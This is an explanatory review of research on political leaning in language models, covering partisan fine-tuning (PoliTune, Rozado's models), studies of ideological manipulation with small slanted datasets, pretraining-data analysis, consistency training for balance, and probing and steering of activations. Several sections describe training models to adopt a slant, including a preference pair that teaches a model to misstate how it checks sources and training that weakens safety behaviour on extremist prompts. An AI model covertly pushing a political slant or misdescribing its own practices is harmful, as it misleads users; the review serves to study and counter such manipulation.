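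The formula comes from a more general problem, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) sets out before using DPO to train models to write political consensus statements. Suppose every response y has a reward r, and the aim is to train a model that has a high average reward but stays close to the reference model. The penalty for moving away is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the best model, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

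Solving that equation for r gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and so cancels in the difference between two rewards. DPO then assumes that a judge prefers a to b with probability σ(r_a − r_b), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the tax example, the trained model implies a 57% chance that the judge prefers the anti-tax response. A smaller β makes a given reward difference change the ideal solution more. A reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies the preferred response's probability relative to the other by 20 when β is 0.1, but by only 1.35 when β is 1.

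### PoliTune: from social media posts to partisan models

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used both kinds of training to make Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B politically partisan. The right-leaning posts came from Truth Social, which has a mostly conservative audience, and the left-leaning posts came from Reddit forums classed as Democratic. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, rated each post 0 if it had no political content, 1 if it leaned the opposite way from the one intended, 2 if it was usable, and 3 if it was strongly partisan. It then wrote an instruction that each selected post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for SFT.

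The posts were often badly written, and the models reproduced their flaws. One version of Llama strongly agreed that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, but gave as its reason that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy. To get cleaner data, the researchers had Llama 3 70B write two new answers to an instruction, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The resulting preference sets for DPO had 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning items.

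Some of these pairs train the model on more than a political position. One pair contains two answers to a question about how the assistant makes sure its sources are credible. In the right-leaning set, the preferred answer describes relying on conservative think tanks, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer describes cross-checking several reputable outlets. Training on this pair discourages the model from trusting the New York Times and also from saying that it checks sources against each other.

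At intervals during training, GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and a script used the models' answers to fill in the Political Compass Test. Both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) moved the scores in the intended direction, and the DPO versions wrote longer, more coherent answers. Training on the raw posts without instructions worked poorly.

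The measurements are weaker than the training. Agiza and colleagues list five prompts for the GPT-4 scores, but two are identical. The four distinct prompts are about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology. They encourage the model to declare a political loyalty, and the answers reveal little about how it would summarise a tax bill. The other measure was the PCT, which has the problems of wording and format that Röttger and colleagues had described. Agiza and colleagues also made no comparison with a model trained on non-political text.

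### Magazines, books and slanted pretraining

Rozado ran a similar experiment on GPT-3.5 with more polished material. He fine-tuned LeftWingGPT on 34,434 snippets of text, including articles from The Atlantic and The New Yorker and extracts from books by Joseph Stiglitz. He fine-tuned RightWingGPT on 31,848 snippets, including articles from National Review and extracts from Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was fine-tuned on 14,293 longer snippets, partly from a think tank that tries to combine left-wing and right-wing perspectives.

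The first two models moved to the intended sides on the political tests, and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre on average. But all three training sets also contained GPT-3.5's answers to political questions, written in the desired style. The experiment can't separate the effect of these answers from that of the magazines and books, and the poor results from raw posts in *PoliTune* suggest that the question-and-answer format may have caused much of the change.

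An earlier experiment trained models on text without such answers. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan text. They built six collections of similar size, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection each from Reddit and news sites. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of holding a conversation, so the team gave it each PCT statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

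The models generally shifted left or right to match the leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Feng and colleagues suggest that initial leanings are hard to alter, or that the models were trained on too little text for too short a time.

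### Would neutral text have moved the scores too?

A before-and-after comparison can mistake a side effect of training for a political effect. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested this with four small models and four tasks. For each task they used one political and one neutral dataset:

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
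| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles |
| Conversation | General conversations | Conversations with voters about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political questions and answers |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

The team gave the PCT to the original and fine-tuned models with ten prompts and eight combinations of sampling settings, producing 2,693 complete runs. Fine-tuning often changed the scores, but the type of data seemed not to matter. Summed over both axes, the results show a significant shift in 26 of 32 cases with neutral data and 24 of 32 with political data. Llama 3's economic score moved by 3.2 points after training on mathematics and by 0.4 after training on political questions and answers.

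Kamal and colleagues conclude that political content made no difference, but they base this on how often the scores moved, not how far or in which direction. When they compare the neutral and political versions directly in their appendix, the social scores differ significantly in at least 13 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The choice of data therefore did matter, although its effect can't be predicted from whether the data was political or neutral.

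This isn't surprising, because the political data didn't consistently take a side. The news articles, for example, came from the left, right and centre. *PoliTune* and Rozado used data that mostly argued for one side and often answered political questions directly, much as the test requires. Both also moved the same original model left with one dataset and right with another, which a general side effect of training couldn't explain. The factor analysis doesn't overturn those results, but it makes a single before-and-after comparison hard to trust.

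Nobody has established why training on mathematics problems changes a model's political score. Narrow training may disturb how a model answers questionnaires. If its answers become more random, its score will move towards the centre even if its views haven't changed. The team expected LoRA to have no effect on politics because it changes so few parameters, but *PoliTune* used the same rank of 16 and changed its models' politics substantially.

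The 2,693 results also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from only 32 fine-tuned models, each questioned up to 80 times. Repeated questioning shows how much a model's score varies with the prompt, but not how much it would vary if the team retrained the model on the same data. The team did train models three times on the scientific summaries, but it reports a comparison of summary quality, not political scores.

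### Which control runs are needed?

To attribute a shift to political slant, researchers need to train several versions that differ in as little else as possible. A good set would include:

- the same questions with left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers
- non-political text of similar length and format
- several training runs per dataset with different random seeds
- test questions that have nothing to do with politics

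*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used Claude to write a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical questions about economics. All the answers were in the same dry academic style and mentioned no parties or politicians. The study then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, and another model scored the copies' responses on other topics from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

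Across ten categories, including criminal justice, medicine and the environment, the left-trained model's average score rose by 0.168 and the right-trained model's fell by 0.186. The average of the two changes, −0.009, estimates the effect shared by both training runs. Half the difference between them, 0.177, estimates the effect of the answers' political slant. Nearly all of the shift therefore depended on that slant. Scores on harmless questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

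The researchers also measured how extreme the models' answers were to 85 prompts about subjects such as race science and white nationalism. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.09, while the right-trained and balanced models both scored 0.28. The right-trained model also scored 0.31 on a matching set of prompts about left-wing extremism, up from 0.11. Much of the increase probably came from a general weakening of the model's safety training rather than from right-wing training specifically.

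### Does training on one issue spread to others?

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one topic at a time and tested them on six. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 instructions on crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Before training, the team removed instructions that also touched on another topic. GPT-4 then labelled the trained models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1).

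GPT-3.5 and Llama both moved in the intended direction on most topics, including those absent from the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender were enough to move Llama's score on immigration from near neutral to about −0.7. A thousand slanted examples had a substantial effect even when mixed with 52,000 general ones.

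GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so its grades might have reflected its own partisan phrasing rather than a change in position. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave the trained models the PCT, and the economic and social scores shifted together in the expected direction. However, the template for generating answers asks for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", so the scores may show which side a model picks when told to be political, more than how it would answer an ordinary user.

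Neither the economics experiment with GPT-4.1 nor some of its variants relied on openly political training data. Fifty examples of workplace advice that explained individual problems in structural terms moved the model left by 0.152, almost as much as the left-leaning economics data did. Human-written question-and-answer material from conservative and libertarian think tanks moved the model right by 0.07, and similar material from progressive ones moved it left by 0.11. Some of that material covered the tested topics, so it is weaker evidence that training on one topic shifts opinions on others. In Gemma 3 12B, the economics data produced smaller shifts, 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

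One reason for the spread may be that the model learned from its pretraining text which opinions tend to occur together. Someone who writes sceptically about regulation is more likely to write sceptically about environmental policy, so training on the first would make the model more likely to produce text by that kind of writer in general. The researchers tested part of this idea by putting five of the training examples into the original model's prompt. On economics, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning produced. On other topics, it usually shifted the model in the same direction, but much less.

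Some of the association may be shallow. When asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the original model chose "right", "clockwise" or a similar option 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after right-leaning economics training and fell to 42% after left-leaning training. Such choices are hardly political judgments, so the shifts suggest that training also strengthens links between words.

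### Where does a leaning enter training?

Developers rarely publish all their training data, but the makers of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, released the data for most stages. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of this data, and of two other models' pretraining data, by political leaning. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data. The ratio was 6.3 in OLMo's SFT data and 4.5 in its DPO data, although a smaller share of those documents was political.

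The team then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, using 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements. OLMo's base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on these issues. The base model's stances correlated at about 0.91 with those in its pretraining data, and the SFT version's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the SFT data.

These high correlations do little to identify the source of the leaning, because Ceron and colleagues also found that the pretraining datasets correlate almost perfectly with each other (0.96 on average). OLMo's answers would therefore probably correlate well with a dataset it had never seen. As the team acknowledges, the results don't show that changing the data would change the model. Showing that requires an experiment like Feng's, in which researchers alter the text and train again.

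Other evidence points to the later stages of training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven small models on invented disputes between countries, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. The models chose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, with a log-odds score of −0.15. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

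In six of the seven families, the later training moved the model in the direction the researchers expected from its developer's home country, towards China for Chinese developers and away from it for Western ones. But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and a six-to-one split could easily occur by chance. Bladon and Bent also accept that the base models may have leanings that their multiple-choice test didn't detect.

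The two studies' findings could both be true. Text about taxes and welfare may lean left throughout the training data, while loyalty to a particular country may come mainly from the developer's later choices. It is also possible that pretraining gives the model a leaning, which even neutral assistant training makes visible by teaching the model to answer questions coherently. Rozado raised this possibility but couldn't test it.

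A side result from Chen's team comes closest to a test. Llama 2 moved left after training only on Alpaca, a general dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers that the team had chosen as neutral material. However, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's answers, and Santurkar and colleagues had found that model's opinions closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The training may have brought out Llama 2's own leaning or passed on that of text-davinci-003.

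### Why the change doesn't reveal the original model's opinion

Tests run after fine-tuning measure the fine-tuned model, not the original. Researchers could turn GPT-3.5 into LeftWingGPT or RightWingGPT by changing the training text, so neither version reveals the original's political leanings. To measure those, researchers still have to prompt the original before fine-tuning, with all the difficulties of prompting.

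If a model adopts left-wing views after fine-tuning on a few examples but needs many more to adopt right-wing ones, it may already have leaned left. Llama 2 showed this kind of asymmetry on immigration, where its original answers were close to neutral. Fine-tuning it on a hundred left-leaning answers about gender moved its immigration score well to the left, while a hundred right-leaning ones barely changed it.

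This is suggestive because the model had room to move in both directions. But the right-leaning answers may have been milder, or conservative views on gender may predict views on immigration less well in the text that Llama learned from. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to match the strength of the two datasets and repeat the training on several topics. Even then, they would only have measured how easily the model moves in each direction, and a model that didn't lean left before training could still be easy to push left.

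How far a model moves depends partly on where it starts, as in the tests with conservative and progressive users. In Chen's results, the largest shifts were to the right, but most of the models had started on the left. These shifts are therefore poor evidence that right-wing training is more effective, or that the models' original left-wing answers were insincere.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

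Developers can use the same techniques to reduce slant. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses DPO to train a model to write unbiased summaries even when the prompt is slanted. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

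The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with LoRA on about 1,000 prompts, half for balance and half for helpfulness. For each balance topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning reference answer. It then scored Qwen's answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with these references, and answers halfway between the two received the highest reward. A model could reach the midpoint by saying nothing of substance, so the researchers multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness reward, which reduced the reward for empty answers to zero.

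They tested the result on matched topics, such as socialism and capitalism, with GPT-5.5 as the judge:

| Model | Balance in tone and framing | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Qwen's lead over the larger models is less impressive because only Qwen was trained for this test. Phan and colleagues' second measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", also has a misleading name, because it averages the helpfulness of individual answers without comparing the two sides. A model that always helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as one that was half as helpful as possible to both.

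Anthropic's even-handedness test provides better evidence because it compares the two sides and uses quite different prompts. Qwen's score on it rose from 82% to 98%. Prompting alone was less successful. When the team gave Claude models Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, the models' answers became more balanced, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

The method also defines balance by the reference answers. If Gemini's left-leaning answers are milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them lies to the right of centre, and training will move the model there. The team checked the reference answers for this asymmetry but hasn't tried using ones written by people.

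Finally, the researchers asked the model to choose between US policy proposals. They report that its preferences became more centrist but stayed in the same range as the original model's. Training can thus make a model write about both sides much more evenly while changing its policy choices far less.

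## How does a probe read political leaning from a model's activations?

Unlike fine-tuning, probing doesn't change the language model's weights, and it doesn't require the model's answers. If a linear probe can predict an author's party from the model's activations on texts that weren't used to fit the probe, those activations contain information that helps predict party.

### Fitting a probe

A probing study usually has four steps:

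1. Collect texts with a known political label, such as tweets by Democrats and Republicans.
2. Run each text through the language model and save the activations, often only the vector for the last token, which can draw on all the earlier ones.
3. Fit a separate linear model to the activations at each layer or attention head.
4. Test each linear model on texts held back from step 3.

Fitting means choosing one weight for each number in the activation vector. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If the label is itself a number, such as a lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, researchers can choose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

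Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖²

- x is the activation vector for one text and y is its label. The sum runs over all the training texts.
- θ is the vector of weights, so θ · x is the prediction.
- ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights.
- λ controls how strongly the formula penalises large weights.

The penalty matters because an activation vector can hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with few texts, some combination of them will fit the training labels by chance. In a simple example with two lawmakers and one number per vector, one lawmaker has x = 1 and a score of 0.4, and the other has x = −1 and a score of −0.4. Without a penalty, the best weight is 0.4. With λ = 1, it is 0.8 / (2 + 1) = 0.27, which pulls both predictions towards zero.

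For a label with two values, such as party, the usual choice is logistic regression:

P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. If w · x + b equals 2 for some tweet, the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that a Republican wrote it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, as in supervised fine-tuning. For this tweet, the loss is 0.13 if the author was a Republican and 2.13 if the author was a Democrat.

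With either formula, the weights define a direction in activation space, and texts whose activations lie further along it get more conservative scores. Researchers can use that direction as a concept vector.

### Two other ways to find the direction

A simpler method is to average the activations of the right-leaning texts and the left-leaning texts separately, then subtract one average from the other. The result is called the difference of class means.

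Another method needs matched pairs, such as a left-wing and a right-wing statement about the same tax. The researcher subtracts one activation vector from the other within each pair and computes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Ordinary principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average, which would remove the average difference that the researcher wants to keep. To avoid this, the researcher can skip that step or reverse the order of half the pairs. The component's sign is arbitrary, so the researcher also has to check which end is the left. Hu and colleagues used this method alongside the difference of means and a logistic probe.

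These methods can give different directions for the same data. In this invented example, each activation vector has two numbers:

| Tweet | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican on the border | 4 | 3 |
| Republican on health care | −2 | −3 |
| Democrat on the border | 2 | 3 |
| Democrat on health care | −4 | −3 |

The second number depends only on the tweet's topic. The first is the second number plus 1 for a Republican's tweet or minus 1 for a Democrat's. The Republican average is (1, 0) and the Democratic average is (−1, 0), so the difference of means uses only the first number. It therefore ranks the Democrat's border tweet as more Republican than the Republican's health care tweet. A logistic probe separates the parties by learning to subtract the second number from the first, which gives 1 for both Republican tweets and −1 for both Democratic ones.

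Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this effect for true and false statements. Multiplying the difference of means by Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, corrects for such overlapping features. They prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds. They also argue that the uncorrected direction can be a better estimate of where the model represents the concept, because logistic regression also gives weight to whatever helps cancel other features. In the table, for example, party changes only the first number, but the best probe uses both.

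### Predicting lawmakers' ideology from their names

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed three open models with 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for conversation. They wrote one prompt for each of 552 politicians from the US Congress of 2019 to 2021, including the president. The prompts, identical except for the name, asked for a statement by the politician and started the model's reply with "In 2019, [name] said that".

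Each model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and the team fitted one ridge probe per head, or 1,024 per model, to predict politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores. They fitted each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half and then swapped the halves. They measured success by the Spearman correlation, which compares how the predicted and real scores rank the politicians and equals 1 if the two rankings match exactly.

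The best single head reached a correlation of 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlations slightly, to between 0.864 and 0.885. The penalty had little effect, since Llama 2's best head reached 0.818 with no penalty and 0.843 with λ = 1,000.

The team then tested whether the linear probes were missing anything by replacing them with small neural networks, which can fit curved relationships. The best correlation barely changed for Llama 2 (0.855), rose for Vicuna (0.872) and fell for Mistral (0.838). This is good evidence that a linear probe misses little of the information a single head contains about these scores.

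To check whether activations contain so much information that a linear probe could predict any label, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians and fitted the probes again. The best heads then reached a correlation of only about 0.15, which is close to what chance would produce. With 552 politicians, a chance correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.04, and the largest of 1,024 such correlations would be near 0.14.

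Kim's team also transformed the scores. Cubing them keeps their order, and the rank correlations stayed at about 0.84 to 0.86, but the share of variance explained fell from about 0.82 to 0.61. Replacing each score y with sin(10y) scrambles the order, and the best correlations fell to about 0.55. The team takes these results as support for a linear representation of ideology.

The sine transformation, however, preserves much of the difference between the parties. A fairly typical Democrat's score of −0.4 becomes +0.76, and a fairly typical Republican's score of +0.5 becomes −0.96. A probe that detected only party could still predict the transformed scores moderately well.

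### How well would party alone do?

The same problem affects the main result. In that Congress, the two parties were nearly equal in size and hardly overlapped on DW-NOMINATE, so party alone is a strong predictor of a politician's rank.

To see how much, put all the politicians in order from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), with the Democrats filling the lower half and the Republicans the upper half. A bare party label is 0 for every Democrat and 1 for every Republican. The correlation between label and rank is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

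- The average of rank times label is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, because half the politicians have label 1 and their average rank is 0.75.
- Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.5 × 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.125.
- The standard deviation is 0.289 for evenly spread ranks and 0.5 for the label.
- The correlation is 0.125 / (0.289 × 0.5) = 0.87.

A list that said only "Democrat" or "Republican" would therefore match or slightly beat the best head in all three models.

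The probes may still have detected more than party. A real probe gives each politician a different score, so it also ranks the members of each party. If it separated the parties perfectly but ordered their members at random, the overall correlation would be 0.75. With perfect separation, the correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r, where r is the average rank correlation within the parties, so Llama's 0.854 implies an r of about 0.42. If the probe placed some politicians on the wrong side, r would probably have to be higher to produce the same correlation.

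The probes do less well when measured by the share of variance they explain. The best probes explained 82% to 83% of the variance in the scores. Party alone would explain 90% if Democrats averaged −0.4 and Republicans +0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each party, which are round numbers close to the real ones.

Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within either party, in the main text or the appendices. These can be much weaker than the overall correlation, and calculating them would have been simple because the predictions were already available. Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, calculated them for a prompting method in which ChatGPT compared senators two at a time. The resulting scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

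The safest reading for now is that these heads distinguish Democrats from Republicans well and probably carry some information about who is more extreme. Showing that they place politicians along a continuous scale would require the same within-party breakdown for the probes, which no one has reported yet.

### From lawmakers to news outlets

A probe given only a name could also succeed because the model has memorised published ideology scores. To address this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, to 400 news outlets. They prompted each model for a statement from a US news source and started the reply with the outlet's name. They then compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles together. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720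 for Vicuna.

News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so a memorised table of those scores can't explain this result. The probes must be detecting something that politicians and news outlets share. That shared feature could still be a rough association with one political camp, since text about Fox News often mentions Republicans. The model may also have seen published ratings of the outlets. Because the input was again only a name, the test shows that the model associates names with political sides, but not whether the probe can detect the slant of an article.

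In another test, the team had the models write essays on subjects such as immigration and abortion and applied the probes to each token. The probes gave liberal scores to a passage about the benefits of immigration and conservative scores to one describing abortion as the ending of a human life. They did not need a politician's name to produce these scores, but these are selected examples, and the team left a systematic evaluation to future work.

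Transfer was weaker outside the United States. For 411 parties around the world, the Llama 2 probes' predictions correlated at 0.531 with left-right scores based on the parties' manifestos. The correlation was above 0.8 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and negative in some other countries. Each country's correlation is based on few parties, but the pattern suggests that the direction reflects the politics of English-speaking countries, mostly the United States, more than a universal left and right. The model may also know less about parties elsewhere.

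### Predicting party from tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from between September 2016 and February 2023, each labelled with the author's party. Tam ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's instruction-following version of the model, and fitted a logistic probe to the residual stream at each layer, whereas Kim's team had probed each attention head separately.

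Tam's measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC rose through the network:

| Layers | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| 5 to 13 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 14 and later | 0.92 to 0.945 |

From layer 14 onwards, probes fitted on different parts of the data also pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.9 or more, where 1 means identical directions.

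Tam chose layer 18 for closer study because the direction was stable there and enough layers remained for a change to affect the output. The headline AUC of 0.945 at that layer comes from scoring the tweets with the finished probe. Cross-validation, which scores only held-out tweets, gives 0.935, the better estimate of performance on new tweets by the same politicians.

The difference of means did much worse at layer 18, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam concludes that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, which a single line between the two averages can't capture. That is possible, but the invented tweets above produce the same kind of gap with one party dimension. The difference of means orders three of their four Republican-Democrat pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.75, while the logistic probe orders all four correctly. Large differences in topic or style that overlap with party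 could therefore explain Tam's result. The covariance correction can't distinguish these explanations, because it helps under both. A better test would be to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether a new probe can still predict party.

### Does the model know more than it says?

Tam also showed the model each tweet and asked for the author's party. The model answered correctly 64.4% of the time. This looks very low next to 0.945, and Tam concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show.

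Accuracy depends on the score cutoff between "Republican" and "Democrat", while the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model scored every Republican tweet above every Democratic one and still answered "Democrat" each time, its AUC would be 1, but its accuracy would be 50% on equal numbers of tweets from each party. Accuracy also depends on the mix of parties. If 60% of the tweets came from Democrats, the same model would be 60% accurate.

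Tam adds that many tweets don't indicate a party. For example, Republican senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December. According to Tam, such tweets lower accuracy but aren't evidence of a flaw in the probe, which scores them near the middle.

This is partly right, but uninformative tweets alone can't account for both results. Suppose that a share s of each party's tweets carries no signal and that every other tweet is easy to classify. Accuracy is then 1 − s/2, because half the guesses about the uninformative tweets are wrong. The AUC is 1 − s²/2, because a pair of tweets, one from each party, is in doubt only if both are uninformative. An AUC of 0.935 corresponds to s = 0.36, and therefore to an accuracy of 82%. An accuracy of 64.4% would require s = 0.71, which would limit the AUC to 0.75.

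The probe probably still outperforms the model's answers, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model contains information missing from its answers. The probe learned from a large set of labelled tweets from this collection, while the model had to answer from a single tweet. A fairer comparison would show the model some labelled examples and calculate an AUC from the probabilities it assigns to the two party names.

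### Control tasks

A probe can score highly because of what it learned in training as much as because of how the model represents politics. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this, using parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

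A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. A layer with a slightly higher AUC for party therefore doesn't necessarily represent party better.

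To run this test on Tam's data, a researcher could assign random labels to authors instead of words, giving each politician one random party for all of their tweets, and fit the probe again. Any AUC above chance would then come mainly from recognising authors. This is a serious possibility, because members of Congress have favourite slogans, hashtags and sign-offs. Even Paul's Festivus greeting becomes informative if last year's was in the training data. The standard remedy is to put all the tweets by one author in either the training set or the test set. Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention splitting the data by author.

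Kim's data don't have this problem, since each politician appears only once. Every name in the test half was therefore new to the probe, so shuffling the labels couldn't have revealed memorisation. Shuffling all the scores also destroys information about both party and who is more extreme.

A control that shuffles labels only within groups would separate the two. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for a similar problem. Its probes predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run of the model. States from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes still did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average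 of 0.26 to 0.28 AUC.

For Kim's study, this would mean shuffling the DW-NOMINATE scores among Democrats and, separately, among Republicans, then refitting the probes. If the refitted probes did as well as the original ones, the originals had detected only party.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend reporting control tasks, using the simplest probe that works and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They add that even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that later layers use it.

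### Topic, names and style

Control tasks don't rule out that a probe is reading some other feature correlated with party, most obviously topic. Suppose that in the invented example Republicans write three of their four tweets about the border and Democrats write three of theirs about health care. The difference of means changes from (2, 0) to (5, 3), and topic accounts for most of it. A probe using this direction would score any text about the border as Republican, including one in favour of open borders.

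A probe can learn to detect topic instead of political leaning. Using matched pairs on the same topic prevents this, as does training on some topics and testing on others. Removing openly political words isn't enough, because Lee and colleagues found that even everyday words in discussions of general topics carry partisan signals that language models can pick up.

It would also help to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only word counts. If that classifier scored close to 0.935 on Tam's tweets, the probe's success would be little evidence of what the language model adds. The low AUC in the earliest layers can't replace that comparison. If the probe uses the vector for the last token, as Tam's account of the stored data suggests, that vector may contain little information about the other words in those layers, so a low AUC there doesn't mean that the words themselves are uninformative.

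Another problem in Kim's study is that even an unfamiliar first name or surname gives a hint about party, because Democrats in that Congress included far more women and members of ethnic minorities than Republicans did. Repeating the test with invented politicians who have similar names would show how much of the correlation depends on these hints.

Style can mislead a probe even when the text has no political content. In a follow-up study, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) applied the layer-18 probe to the same model's activations for 84 unfinished sentences, from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is". Positive scores are meant to indicate a Republican leaning. Nearly all the sentences scored above zero, although the model completed them in a balanced way. Their average score was 0.169, compared with 0.080 for Republican tweets.

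Tam split the activations into simpler features to find the reason. One feature, which responds to formal text with numbered points and citations, added about 0.03 to the average. Most of the tweets that activated it strongly came from Republicans, so the probe scores that format as slightly Republican. A larger part, 0.114, was the same for every sentence, and Tam attributes it to the average position of congressional tweets on this scale. Unless Tam centred the tweets' scores first, that explanation fits them poorly, because they average −0.086 for Democrats and +0.080 for Republicans, on either side of zero.

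A score of zero on such a probe doesn't mean a text is politically neutral. Kim's probes gave positive average scores to ordinary essays by all three models, from 0.048 for Vicuna to 0.143 for Mistral, but these scores don't necessarily mean the essays were conservative. Differences in score between texts of the same kind, topic and format are safer to interpret.

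## Does changing those activations change what the model says?

A linear probe may have found activations that track party but that no later layer uses, in which case changing them wouldn't change what the model writes. Steering tests for this possibility. Researchers keep the prompt and the weights fixed, change the activations along a concept vector, and compare the resulting text with what the model writes without the change.

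### Adding and removing a direction

To push a model towards one side, researchers add a multiple of the concept vector to an activation:

x′ = x + s · v

- x is the original activation and x′ is the altered one.
- v is the concept vector, which here points from left to right.
- s is the strength. A positive value pushes to the right and a negative value to the left.

In the invented tweets used earlier to explain probes, the first number depended on both topic and party, and the second depended only on topic. The Democrat's tweet about the border had x = (2, 3). If v is the difference of class means, scaled to (1, 0), and s = 2, then x + sv = (4, 3), which is the vector for a Republican's tweet about the border.

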